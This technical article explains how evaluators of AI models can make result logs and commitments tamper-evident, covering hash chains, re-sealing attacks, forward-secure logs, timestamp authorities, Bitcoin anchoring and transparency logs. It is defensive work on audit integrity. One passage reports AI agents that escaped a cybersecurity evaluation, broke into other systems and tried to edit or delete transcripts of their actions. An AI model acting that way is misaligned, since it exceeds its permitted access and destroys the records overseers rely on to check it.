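The fifteen hashes are published on Anthropic's own website, which it can edit. Anthropic edited the page on 9 April to update the list of authors, and added a note about the change. Nothing technical would have stopped it from also replacing a hash without a note, then later revealing a file written in the summer that matched the new hash.

The proof of date therefore comes from copies that other people made. If a web archive saved the page on 8 April, a verifier can conclude that the matching files existed by then, but if the earliest independent copy dates from 17 July, the hashes prove only that the files existed by 17 July. A timestamp service can supply such evidence from the start, so verifiers do not have to depend on someone else having saved the page.

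Anthropic has since sealed many more findings. The public ledger of hashes it started on 22 May held 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), readers can check an opened entry by downloading the finding's file from its page, calculating the file's SHA-3-512 digest and comparing it with the ledger. The file, in a canonical encoding, contains the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a digest of the proof of concept. This commitment is different from the April one, so opening the ledger entry doesn't open the April hash, even if both cover the same flaw.

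Anthropic has changed how it describes the dates in the ledger's "Date committed" column. In May, Anthropic (2026) presented the hashes as a way to prove that a finding existed and when it was committed, without revealing its content. On the November page, Anthropic (2026) explains that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day on which it calculated the hash or first listed it. The column is therefore no evidence of date for a verifier who doesn't trust Anthropic. The correction is to the company's credit, but readers can see that the wording changed only because an outside website has a copy of the May page.

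*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a public mailing list for software security on 23 May, quoted the ledger's headline figures of 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 projects. The post is good outside evidence for those totals, but it doesn't show when any single hash was published. A saved copy of the ledger's front page would be only slightly more useful, because the page lists only the ten latest entries and shows 12 of each digest's 128 characters, which is too few to be binding. A saved copy of the full ledger would let outsiders hold Anthropic to its hashes.

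In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted 27 open entries in June and found ten others still sealed after the 90-day limit in Anthropic's disclosure policy, which allows extensions. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. After the ledger's next bulk update, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 2,736 entries, with 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. He also noticed that the ledger's reveal dates didn't match the days the details appeared. Neither review reports recalculating any hashes, so they don't establish whether the opened files match their hashes.

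Each revision of the ledger also includes a SHA-3-512 checksum of the data behind the page. Anthropic offers it as a way to verify any figure on the page, and it would reveal an accidental mismatch between the page and the data. But Anthropic publishes the checksum on the same page, so it does not protect against re-sealing.

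## Why a log the evaluator keeps alone can be rewritten

An evaluator who keeps a running log of results can go beyond a checksum by using a hash chain, which makes an edited entry inconsistent with the entries after it. But an evaluator who holds the only copy can rewrite those later entries to match.

### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. For the record r_i in position i, the evaluator calculates

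h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

and stores h_i next to the record. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, usually a row of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

This is easy to follow by hand with a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of right answers, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 200-question test every day from Monday to Friday. The pass mark is 170 right answers, and the model misses it on Tuesday with 168.

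| Entry | Right answers | Hash | Right answers after the edit | Hash after re-sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Monday | 171 | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| 2, Tuesday | 168 | 365 | 174 | 371 |
| 3, Wednesday | 176 | 731 | 176 | 773 |
| 4, Thursday | 181 | 298 | 181 | 592 |
| 5, Friday | 172 | 258 | 172 | 316 |

Tuesday's hash is 365, the last three digits of 7 × 171 + 168 = 1,365. If an intruder changes only the 168, to 174, a verifier who repeats the calculation gets 371 instead of 365. If the intruder also replaces Tuesday's hash with 371, Wednesday's hash no longer matches, because 7 × 371 + 176 = 2,773, which gives 773 where the log has 731.

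A hash chain therefore exposes disk errors and edits by someone who can change one entry but not the ones after it. Checking the chain can also locate the damage. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, software recalculates the chain from the start and reports whether the first fault is a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or a wrong hash of the entry itself.

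### Re-sealing the log

The evaluator can change every entry, so it can do the following:

1. It changes Tuesday's 168 to 174.
2. It recalculates Tuesday's hash, which is now 371.
3. It uses 371 to recalculate Wednesday's hash, and carries on to Friday. The new hashes are 773, 592 and 316.
4. It signs entries 2 to 5 again with its own key.
5. It deletes the old version.

A verifier who receives only the new log finds that all five hashes and all five signatures are correct, and nothing in the log shows that the model ever scored 168.

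Re-sealing a long log that uses SHA-256 is just as easy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a chained log for the actions of AI agents, with software that took about 48 microseconds to write an entry. At that speed, an evaluator could rebuild a log of 10,000 entries in about half a second.

### Signatures, version histories and dates

Signatures and dates don't prevent an evaluator from rewriting its own log, because it can sign the altered log again and leave the old dates in it. The proof of tamper detection in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* assumes an attacker who can see signatures on many records but doesn't have the signing key, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who re-signs its own log.

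Git histories are hash chains too, since each version includes the digest of the one before. But Git has standard commands that rewrite history and automatically recalculate the later digests. Programmers use them to tidy up their work before sharing it. Uploading the history to a hosting site doesn't prevent rewriting, because the owner of a project can usually overwrite the uploaded copy. A colleague who had downloaded the earlier history could detect the change, but only by comparing the rewritten version with their own copy.

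### Logs that destroy their old keys

One way to protect old entries is to destroy the keys that could re-seal them. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, designed "forward-secure" logs of this kind for machines that an intruder might take over. The logs rely on a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that nobody can calculate without a secret key. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme:

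1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, it calculates the next hash in the chain and a MAC of that hash under the current key.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, then destroys the old key.

Suppose a hacker breaks into the machine on Thursday evening, when it holds only Friday's key. The hacker can write false entries from then on, but can't compute a new MAC for Tuesday without Tuesday's key, and nobody can run the hash function backwards to get that key. The trusted machine has the starting key, so it can derive all the others and check every MAC.

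The trusted machine has to check the MAC on every entry. Schneier and Kelsey treated a correct MAC on the last entry as enough, since the last hash depends on all the earlier records. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik found an attack that defeats this check. The hacker changes Tuesday's score, recalculates the hashes, which need no key, and adds a Friday entry with a valid MAC. The MACs from Tuesday to Thursday are now wrong, but a trusted machine that checks only Friday's won't detect the change.

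This protection is useful to an honest evaluator because an intruder, possibly the model under test, could alter the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into other companies' systems. Independent investigators documented attempts by the agents to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts of their actions.

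A dishonest evaluator can defeat the scheme by copying the starting key before the first entry. It can then derive all the other keys from that one, change Tuesday's score and write new MACs for the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey allow the logging machine to generate the starting key, and they assume that it deletes old keys. They suggest the scheme for a computer controlled by a "marginally-trusted person or entity" who wants to change past entries. This works only if that person can't read the keys, for instance because they are inside tamper-resistant hardware, but an evaluator that runs the logging software on its own server can read them.

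### What an anchor adds

Suppose instead that on Wednesday evening the evaluator sends the latest hash, 731, to a verifier, who keeps it. This copy is called an anchor. If the evaluator re-seals the log on Friday, the third hash becomes 773, and the verifier can see that it doesn't match the anchor.

With the toy function, the evaluator could get around the anchor by also changing Wednesday's 176 to 134, because 7 × 371 + 134 = 2,731, which brings the hash back to 731. Nobody can feasibly make such an adjustment with SHA-256. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* proves that if two different logs end in the same hash, there must be a collision somewhere in them. The proof works backwards from the last hash. If the inputs to that hash differ, they are a collision. If they are identical, the same reasoning applies one entry earlier, and it must eventually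 reach a collision because the logs differ somewhere.

The proof has a gap when the logs differ in length, because the backward walk can reach the start of the shorter log without finding a collision. The evaluator would then need a record that hashes to the starting row of zeros. Finding one is also infeasible with SHA-256, and storing the number of entries with the anchor rules out this case completely.

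Wednesday's anchor locks in the first three entries, but the evaluator can still rewrite Thursday's and Friday's. The anchor also doesn't show that the first three were accurate when the verifier received the hash. If the evaluator changed Tuesday's score on Tuesday night, the anchor locks in the false score.

A regulator, a timestamp service or a public blockchain can hold the anchor, as long as the evaluator can't change it. Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that machines send each other their latest hashes and record what they receive, so that a cheat would have to alter several logs. A log on another of the evaluator's servers doesn't count as an anchor. Brömme points out that even an append-only log requires trust in the operator if the same organisation runs it.

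### Daily and hourly anchoring

How much of its log an evaluator can still rewrite depends on how often it anchors the log to an external timestamp. Suppose Tuesday's test finishes at 10:20 with 168 correct answers, and at 15:00 the evaluator learns that a failed test will delay the model's release.

| | Anchor every midnight | Anchor every hour |
|---|---|---|
| When the anchor fixes Tuesday's result | midnight | 11:00 |
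| Time available to change it | 13 hours 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Can the evaluator still change it at 15:00? | yes | no |
| Most entries open to change, at one every ten minutes | 144 | 6 |
| Anchors per year | 365 | 8,760 |

Hourly anchoring prevents the change at 15:00, but not one made at 10:21 by an evaluator who dislikes the score. A program could hold back every failing score and change it before the next anchor. More frequent anchoring therefore works best against changes prompted by later news. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for enforcing limits on AI agents, describes such a log as "tamper-evident, not tamper-proof" between checkpoints and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer.

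Cost is rarely a reason to anchor only once a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated $2.30 for 1,000 anchors on a low-cost blockchain, from measured usage and assumed fees. At that rate, hourly anchors would cost about $20 a year and daily ones less than $1. An evaluator can also anchor after particular events instead of at fixed times. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. An evaluator with a few official results a week can anchor each one as soon as the run ends.

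The anchoring schedule needs to be public, and someone has to check that the evaluator follows it. Otherwise, an evaluator who wants more time can skip an anchor due at 11:00 and blame a network failure.

### Deleting the newest entries

Suppose the evaluator runs a sixth test on Saturday, the model gets only 161 answers right, and the evaluator deletes the entry. The log again ends with Friday's hash, 258, so the evaluator has nothing to recalculate or sign, and an anchor from Friday evening still matches.

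Any log cut short in this way passes the internal checks, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a screening system for gene-editing plans, therefore lets the verifier check the log against a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. If the evaluator had anchored Saturday's hash, 967, the verifier would not find it in the log, and the count would show how many entries were missing. This does not protect entries added since the last anchor.

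While a forward-secure log is still open, a hacker can also delete its newest entries without detection. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack, and note that a hacker would want to remove those entries because they may record the break-in. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine can't check how many entries there should be until the logging machine writes a special closing entry and destroys its last key. Ma and Tsudik propose merging the check values of all the entries into one running value and erasing the earlier values. A hacker who removes the last entry then lacks the older value that would match the shorter log, but the log's owner could have kept a copy of it.

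An evaluator can make a deleted result easier to spot by logging the start of each test and anchoring that entry before the score exists. If it later deletes the result, the start entry remains, and the evaluator has to explain why no result follows. Schneier and Kelsey's logging machine similarly registers each new log with the trusted machine, so that an intruder can't erase the whole log and pretend it never existed.

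### Which protections the AI logging designs include

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of entries, and blockchain anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depends on it. The Merkle check, with batches of 100 entries, detected tampering at all ten positions. But the other hashes were left unchanged in these tests, and a cheating evaluator would recompute them.

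In another of their tests, which is closer to re-sealing, a second recorder wrote alternative versions of the log with correct hashes. The verifier detected all ten versions with anchors and none without them. An evaluator could still keep two logs, anchor both, and show the better one, so each recorder publishes where its anchors will appear and under which identity. The verifier needs to know this before the evaluation, or the evaluator could choose between logs afterwards.

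*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about decisions by AI systems, grades evidence in three levels. The lowest requires only consistent hashes, so an attacker can meet it by fabricating a new chain. The middle level adds a signature from a key that the verifier accepts. At the highest level, an independent witness signs the latest hash, its position, the length of the chain and the time, which exposes any re-sealing or deletion up to that point. The verifier must decide whether the witness is independent, since one organisation can hold two keys. Abak has used the format to carry output from LightEval, a program for testing language models, but only as a personal experiment.

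The released version of *BioFirewall* has a hash chain and can add a secret key to it, but the same administrator controls the log and the software that checks it. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this administrator could rewrite the log and recompute the chain. *BioFirewall* can send its latest hash to an outside store, but whoever installs it must find someone to run that store.

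## Timestamps from an outside authority

A timestamp authority is an outside service that signs a hash along with the time it received the hash. An evaluator can send it the commitment to a pass mark, or the latest hash of a log, and get back an anchor whose date the evaluator didn't write.

The method goes back to the early 1990s, when Haber and Stornetta looked for a replacement for the inventor's laboratory notebook (*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, 1991). A notary can stamp a notebook at intervals, and its pages are sewn and numbered, so a page inserted later tends to leave signs. A digital file, however, can be edited without leaving any sign on the disk.

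### Haber and Stornetta's two schemes

The two researchers started from a deliberately naive design, a "digital safety-deposit box". A client sends a document to a service, which notes the date and time and keeps a copy. If anyone later doubts the document, they compare it with the copy. Haber and Stornetta found four problems with this:

- The service can read the document, and so can anyone who intercepts it on the way.
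- Long documents are expensive to send and store.
- The service may lose or damage its copy, or record the wrong time.
- The service can help a client cheat by recording a false date.

Sending only a hash solves the first two problems. If the service then adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns them, the client can check the result at once and the service doesn't have to store anything. Collusion is still possible, because a dishonest service can sign any date.

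Their first remedy for collusion was to link the timestamps in a chain. Suppose the evaluator's request is number 500. Certificate 500 contains the evaluator's hash and the time, the hash and time from request 499, and a digest of the earlier links. Once the next request arrives, the service tells the evaluator who made it. A suspicious verifier can then ask client 501 for their certificate, which should contain the evaluator's hash, and go on to client 502 and beyond.

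To backdate a record to Tuesday, the service would have to fit the record's hash into certificates that Tuesday's other clients already hold. It can't give a record a future date either, because the certificate would have to include hashes that nobody has sent yet. The only attack Haber and Stornetta could see was for the service to prepare a chain of fake certificates longer than the verifier would be willing to check. They also described a version that links each request to the next k requests, so that a verifier can still check the chain when some clients have lost their certificates.

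The second remedy has no central service. The client feeds its hash into a public pseudorandom generator, a calculation that turns a short input into a long, unpredictable output. The output selects k other users, who each sign the hash and the time. To cheat, a client needs a hash that selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the users are dishonest, finding one takes about (1/ε)^k attempts, which is 10^20 with one user in ten dishonest and 20 signatures. Even if 90% of users were dishonest, 400 signatures would require about 2 × 10^18 attempts.

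Haber and Stornetta noted that the cheat would also have to find a plausible document with the convenient hash. This obstacle largely disappears for a salted evaluation record, because the evaluator can keep trying new salts without changing the pass mark, so all the security has to come from the number of signatures.

Linking was the scheme that reached the market. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the chain's current hash circled in the *New York Times*. Printing the hash defeats a fake chain because thousands of readers and libraries hold the newspaper, and the fake chain would have to end in the printed hash, which would take a collision. In a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust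 Management*, Haber and Stornetta name the reliable availability of certain hash values as one of the two things the security of their time-stamps depends on. But a verifier who trusts only the newspaper gets a coarse date, because the record could have joined the chain at any time before the edition went to press.

### How RFC 3161 works

Many timestamp authorities now follow the internet standard RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) published as *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The standard keeps the hash and the signature from the 1991 paper but doesn't require linking.

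Suppose the evaluator wants to date c, the salted commitment to its pass mark of 0.85 and its seed of 42.

1. The evaluator sends c to the authority, with the name of the hash function and usually a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once. Since c is already a SHA-256 digest, it needs no further hashing.
2. The authority checks that c has the right length for a SHA-256 digest. It should refuse any hash function that it knows to be weak. The standard forbids it to examine the digest in any other way, and it never receives the record.
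3. The authority signs a token, using a key that it keeps only for timestamps, and sends it back.
4. The evaluator checks the token and stores it with the record and the salt.

The main fields of the token are these:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digest and hash function | c, SHA-256 | ties the token to the record |
| Time | 2 February 2026, 09:00:00 UTC | when the authority created the token |
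| Accuracy | 1 second | how far the time may be off in either direction |
| Serial number | 48213 | distinguishes the token from all others by this authority |
| Ordering flag | false | whether the times alone put this authority's tokens in order |
| Nonce | the evaluator's random number | shows that the token answers this request |
| Policy | an identifying number | the rules under which the authority issued the token |

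In step 4, the evaluator checks the authority's signature and its certificate, a signed statement of who holds the signing key. The evaluator also checks that the digest, hash function and nonce match its request, that nobody has revoked the certificate, and that the policy is acceptable. The nonce prevents someone on the network from passing off an old reply to an otherwise identical request as new.

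A later verifier repeats most of these checks but skips the nonce, because the verifier never sent the request. The verifier recalculates c from the opened record and salt and compares it with the digest in the token. The verifier must also decide whether to trust the authority named in the certificate, and shouldn't leave that decision to the evaluator. Adams and colleagues point out that an organisation may run an authority for its own internal use. If the evaluator runs the authority, its token is no better evidence of the date than a date the evaluator typed.

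### What a valid token proves

The token in the example is accurate to one second, so it proves that c existed no later than 09:00:01. Nobody can feasibly write a new record to fit an existing SHA-256 digest, so the record c was computed from also existed by then. This holds only if the authority was honest, its clock was right and its key was safe.

The token doesn't show how long before 09:00 the evaluator wrote the record. As Haber and Stornetta explain, time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, so a timestamp is generally evidence only against backdating. The token also doesn't show who sent the request, because the standard forbids the authority from naming the requester in it.

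As with two anchored logs, an evaluator can get two different pass marks timestamped and show only the convenient one, because the standard doesn't require the authority to publish a list of what it has stamped. A transparency log, which is a public list of entries, can make the other timestamp visible.

Putting two tokens in order requires some care. The baseline policy in Pinkas, Pope and Ross (2003), *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)*, asks for an accuracy of one second or better. Take two tokens with an accuracy of exactly one second. The first has a time of 09:00:00, so the authority created it between 08:59:59 and 09:00:01. If the second has a time of 09:00:01.5, its range runs from 09:00:00.5 to 09:00:02.5. The ranges overlap, and either token could have come first. With a time of 09:00:03, the second token's range starts at 09:00:02 and the order is clear.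 In general, the difference between the two times must be greater than the sum of the two accuracies:

|t₂ − t₁| > a₁ + a₂

If the ordering flag is true, a verifier can sort tokens from the same authority by their times alone, however close together those times are. The flag doesn't help sort tokens from different authorities.

The order of the tokens can also differ from the order of events. An evaluator could run the test on Monday, choose the pass mark on Tuesday after seeing the score, have it stamped that day, and have the results stamped on Wednesday. The tokens would correctly show that the authority stamped the pass mark before the results. To rule this out, the verifier needs not-before evidence showing that the test ran after the authority stamped the pass mark.

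### When the authority cheats or loses its key

RFC 3161 gives a verifier no technical way to detect collusion between the authority and the party requesting a timestamp. If the authority agrees in April to sign a February date, the token looks the same as an honest one. The standard sets the message format and leaves the authority to publish its own security policy, which clients can accept or refuse. In practice, verifiers rely on auditors and on the authority's fear of losing business.

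Someone who steals the authority's signing key can also sign tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. They suggest two ways to verify the genuine tokens. If the authority kept a record of every token it issued, the thief's tokens will be missing from it. Or the client may have a second token for the same hash from another authority.

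An authority can also revoke a certificate to retire a key that nobody has stolen. If it gives a reason, tokens issued before the revocation remain valid. If it leaves the reason out, the standard treats all tokens signed with that key as invalid, so an honest evaluator can lose its evidence because of the authority's omission.

Certificates also expire, which makes an old token harder to rely on but doesn't make it false. Authorities often stop publishing revocation notices for expired certificates, so the verifier may never learn that the signing key was later stolen. Faster computers or better mathematics may also make it possible to forge the signature.

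An evaluator can keep a timestamp verifiable by having the old token timestamped again while it is still valid. Suppose the evaluator's first token dates from 2026 and its certificate expires in 2036. In 2035 the evaluator gets a new token that covers the old one. A verifier in 2045 can use the new token to confirm that the old one existed in 2035, when nobody could have forged it. The evaluator has to repeat this before each certificate expires. Renewing after the key has failed doesn't help, because the old token could have been forged by then.

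A later standard, RFC 4998, defines a format for such chains of renewals. It also covers the case in which the hash function is weakening. Timestamping the old token is then not enough, because someone might eventually construct a different record with the same digest, and the old token would match that record too. The evaluator has to hash the original record again with a stronger function, together with the old tokens, and timestamp the result, which requires the original files. An evaluator with thousands of records can put them in a Merkle tree and renew them all with one token for the root.

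### Using several authorities

Having several authorities timestamp the same hash makes collusion harder, provided the verifier decides in advance which authorities count. If the verifier accepts a single token from any authority, a longer list of authorities only gives the evaluator more chances to find a dishonest one.

Suppose the verifier requires tokens from three named authorities and receives them with the times 09:00, 09:02 and 09:05. If at least one authority is honest, the record existed by 09:05. If at least two are honest, it existed by 09:02, because at least one of the two earliest tokens must come from an honest authority. The authorities should also be independent in practice, since three brands that use the same company's servers and keys count as one authority.

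### Qualified timestamps in EU law

Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, a "qualified" timestamp comes from a provider that national authorities have approved and supervise. Courts presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data it covers is unchanged, and every member state must recognise it. Courts can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but they make no such presumption about it.

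The presumption means that whoever disputes the date on a qualified token has to produce evidence against it. With an ordinary token, the evaluator may have to show that the authority's clock and key were reliable. Racioppi plans for this in *Mandato*, with ordinary RFC 3161 tokens as the baseline for the log's checkpoints and qualified ones as the goal.

### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

A public blockchain can replace the authority's signature. Bitcoin records its transactions in blocks that form a hash chain. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by searching for one whose hash falls below a target. The target is so low that the whole network finds a block only about every ten minutes. To insert a digest into a month-old block, a cheat would have to redo that block and about 4,300 later ones faster than everyone else extends the real chain.

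OpenTimestamps is a free system that uses Bitcoin in this way:

1. The evaluator's software hashes the file, mixes in a random value, and sends the result to several public servers called calendars.
2. Each calendar collects digests from many users in a Merkle tree and puts the root into a single Bitcoin transaction.
3. A miner includes the transaction in a block. The block's header contains the root of another Merkle tree, which covers all the transactions in the block.
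4. The evaluator's software fetches the hashes that connect its file to the block header and saves them as a proof.

Batching makes this cheap because a calendar that collects a million digests pays for only one transaction. Each user's path through the calendar's tree has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The verifier hashes the file, follows the path upwards, and compares the result with the header in a copy of the Bitcoin chain. The calendar can lose or delay a digest, but it can't backdate one.

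Until a block includes the transaction, which often takes a few hours, the evaluator is relying on the calendar to complete the proof. If the calendar shuts down before then, the evaluator never gets a complete proof from it, so the software sends each digest to more than one calendar.

A block's time is only approximate, because the miner sets it. Bitcoin's rules accept any time that is later than the median of the previous eleven blocks' times and no more than two hours ahead of the clock on the computer that checks it. The median is usually about an hour in the past, so a miner can make a block look roughly an hour older than it is, or two hours newer. Making a block look older is the harmful error for not-after evidence, because it makes the record look older too. A Bitcoin block therefore can't show that an evaluator fixed a pass mark twenty minutes before a test.

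Blocks also don't reliably show the order of events. Brömme warns that the order on the chain can instead reflect batching, fees and delays. If an evaluator submits a pass mark at 09:00 and a score at 09:30, the pass mark may end up in the later block.

The two methods compare as follows:

| | RFC 3161 token | OpenTimestamps proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | one authority's honesty, clock and key | that no cheat controls most of Bitcoin's mining power |
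| Precision | about a second | a few hours |
| Wait for full proof | seconds | often hours |
| Cost to the evaluator | nothing at some authorities, a fee at others | nothing, since the calendars pay the Bitcoin fees |
| Durability | needs renewal before the certificate expires | lasts while SHA-256 is secure and copies of the chain survive |
| Needed for checking | the token and the authority's certificates | the proof and Bitcoin's block headers |
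| Presumption in EU law | yes, if qualified | no |

An evaluator who can spare a few minutes should use both the authority's token and a Bitcoin proof. The token gives a precise time immediately, and the Bitcoin proof remains valid even if someone later steals the authority's key.

### A study that used both methods

Panossian (2026) did this with every file sealed for *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, an AI study from August 2026. Two OpenAI models turned short accounts of psychological theories into programs, working from prompts that presented a theory either as ordinary prose or as labelled instructions. The study tested whether the labelled version made the two models' programs behave more alike. The results met only 19 of 108 criteria, so the answer was no by the rules that Panossian had fixed in advance.

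Panossian got an RFC 3161 token from a commercial authority for each sealed file and also sent the file's digest to three OpenTimestamps calendars. Panossian's stated reason for using both methods is that they "fail differently". When Panossian counted, 71 of the 76 OpenTimestamps proofs had reached Bitcoin blocks, and the other five were from that day.

The precise time in the RFC 3161 tokens was the more useful part. The authority stamped the study's design at 17:33:22 UTC on 7 August. At 19:28:00, a US government service published the random number that decided which prompts got which format. The study's software checked both times and would have stopped if the stamp had not come first. The gap was 1 hour 54 minutes, far more than any plausible error in the authority's clock. The study also stamped its full set of 320 requests before sending any of them to the models, and required OpenAI's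 creation time for each reply to be later than that stamp. Because OpenAI gives creation times only in whole seconds, the software rejected any reply from the same second as the stamp.

The order of some events still depends on the study's own records. Panossian sealed the negative verdict on the first of two hypotheses at 03:07 on 8 August, and the record puts the analysis of the second at 10:57. The study needed both hypotheses to succeed, so Panossian argues that no later result could have changed the study's overall outcome. The token proves that the first verdict existed by 03:07, but the time of the second analysis appears to come from the study's own log, so a sceptic could still ask whether someone had looked at those results earlier.

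The study's software verified the same stored tokens again before each of 1,280 runs. Three of these checks exceeded a 30-second limit, apparently because the computer was busy, so the second part of the study failed one of its own validity rules. Completing the Bitcoin proofs was also a problem, because adding the missing hashes would have changed proof files that the study had already sealed. Panossian tells readers to complete a copy and leave the original unchanged.

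Panossian names two things the timestamps can't prove. The first is that nobody sent the models extra requests outside the study's software. OpenAI doesn't publicly sign its replies, and its service didn't filter out repeated requests, so a dishonest experimenter could have tried the prompts privately without leaving a trace in the sealed files.

The second concerns what Panossian learned from earlier attempts. The published run was the fourth that Panossian had sealed. The first stopped because of a missing file, and the second because the computer went into standby. The third collected all 320 replies before a check found that the next command couldn't run. Panossian sealed a dated account of each failure before starting again, and reports that nobody had read any results. The archive of the third attempt lists 2,931 files, none of them containing results, but it can't show what anyone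 did with the replies elsewhere. Panossian concedes that the earlier attempts could have influenced the design and thresholds of the fourth, for example by revealing which parts of the design were fragile.

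## Public append-only logs

Unlike a timestamp authority, a transparency log makes every entry public, and anyone can detect when the operator removes or changes an old entry. An evaluator who enters two commitments in the log can't later hide one of them.

A public append-only log works only if outsiders can check that entries have only been added, never changed or removed, and if that check takes little computation even when the log has millions of entries.

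### From chains to trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the logger may try to cheat. The logger writes the log and signs a new hash of the whole log after each event. Auditors collect the signed hashes and demand proof that they are consistent with one another. With a hash chain, an auditor who holds Monday's hash and Friday's has to fetch every event in between to confirm that one leads to the other. Proving that a randomly chosen event is in a hash chain of 80 million events would take 40 million hashes on average. Their prototype needed only 3,100 bytes for that proof because it stored the events in a Merkle tree, the same structure that lets an evaluator commit to 200 questions and reveal only one.

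The tree makes two kinds of proof short. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log begins with all the entries of an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order.

The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates with which websites identify themselves to browsers. A hacker may trick a certification authority, the company that issues these certificates, into giving them one for somebody else's site. The logs don't prevent this, but the site's owner can watch them for certificates it never ordered. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) defines the tree exactly and points out that the mechanism would work for any kind of data. It formally replaces RFC 6962, but the tree calculation is the same in both.

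### An eight-entry log, worked through

Suppose a log holds eight commitments from various evaluators, and the one in our running example is entry 3. The toy hash function from the hash chain keeps the numbers small: multiply the left hash by 7, add the right hash, and keep the last three digits. The hashes of the eight entries are 412, 287, 538, 164, 905, 346, 671 and 220. The operator combines them in pairs, then combines the results:

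| Entries covered | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 7 × 412 + 287 = 3,171 | 171 |
| 3–4 | 7 × 538 + 164 = 3,930 | 930 |
| 5–6 | 7 × 905 + 346 = 6,681 | 681 |
| 7–8 | 7 × 671 + 220 = 4,917 | 917 |
| 1–4 | 7 × 171 + 930 = 2,127 | 127 |
| 5–8 | 7 × 681 + 917 = 5,684 | 684 |
| 1–8 (the root) | 7 × 127 + 684 = 1,573 | 573 |

A verifier who has entry 3 and the root wants to confirm that the entry is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: 164, 171 and 684.

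1. The verifier hashes entry 3, which gives 538, and combines it with 164 to get 930.
2. It combines 171 with 930 to get 127.
3. It combines 127 with 684 to get 573, which matches the root.

The entry's position tells the verifier which hash goes on the left at each step. The verifier never needs the other seven entries.

Suppose the verifier had saved the root when the log held only six entries. The left half was already complete, so that root combined 127 with 681. Since 7 × 127 + 681 = 1,570, the root was 570. To show that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one, the operator sends a consistency proof, which here is also three hashes: 127, 681 and 917.

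1. The verifier combines 127 with 681 and gets 570, the old root.
2. It combines 681 with 917 and gets 684.
3. It combines 127 with 684 and gets 573, the new root.

The hashes 127 and 681 cover the first six entries, and both roots depend on them, so those entries must be the same in both versions.

If the operator had altered entry 5 in the meantime, changing its hash from 905 to 925, the hash for entries 5 and 6 would now be 821 and the new root 553. Neither 821 nor the original 681 would pass both checks. With 821, the first step gives 710 instead of 570. With 681, the last step gives 573 instead of 553. The toy function is weak enough that the operator could find other numbers that satisfy both checks, but with SHA-256 this would require finding a collision.

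An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. That is 3 hashes for eight entries and 27 for 77 million. A consistency proof needs at most one more, according to Laurie and colleagues.

Short proofs only help if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a logger who knows nobody will audit a particular signed hash can tamper with whatever it covers. They suggest that auditors can check a random selection. If auditors check one signed hash in ten, a logger who cheats on 50 of them has about a 0.5% chance of avoiding detection. But an evaluator may need only one change, and a logger who cheats only once avoids detection 90% of the time.

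### Checkpoints and split views

A checkpoint is the log operator's signed statement of the log's size and root at one moment, such as "8 entries, 573". Inclusion and consistency proofs both rely on checkpoints, but neither shows that everyone has received the same checkpoint, so an attack remains possible.

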